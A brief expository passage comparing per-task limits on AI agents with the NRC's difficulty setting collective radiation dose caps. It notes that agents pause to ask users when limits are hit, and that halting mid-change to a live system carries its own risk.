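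An aggregate limit is easier to set for agents than for reactors. The NRC saw no workable way to choose a cap on collective dose, but a user can choose a limit for each task and raise it later. If the limit is too low, the agent usually pauses and asks the user, although an agent that stops halfway through changing a live system could leave it worse than before.
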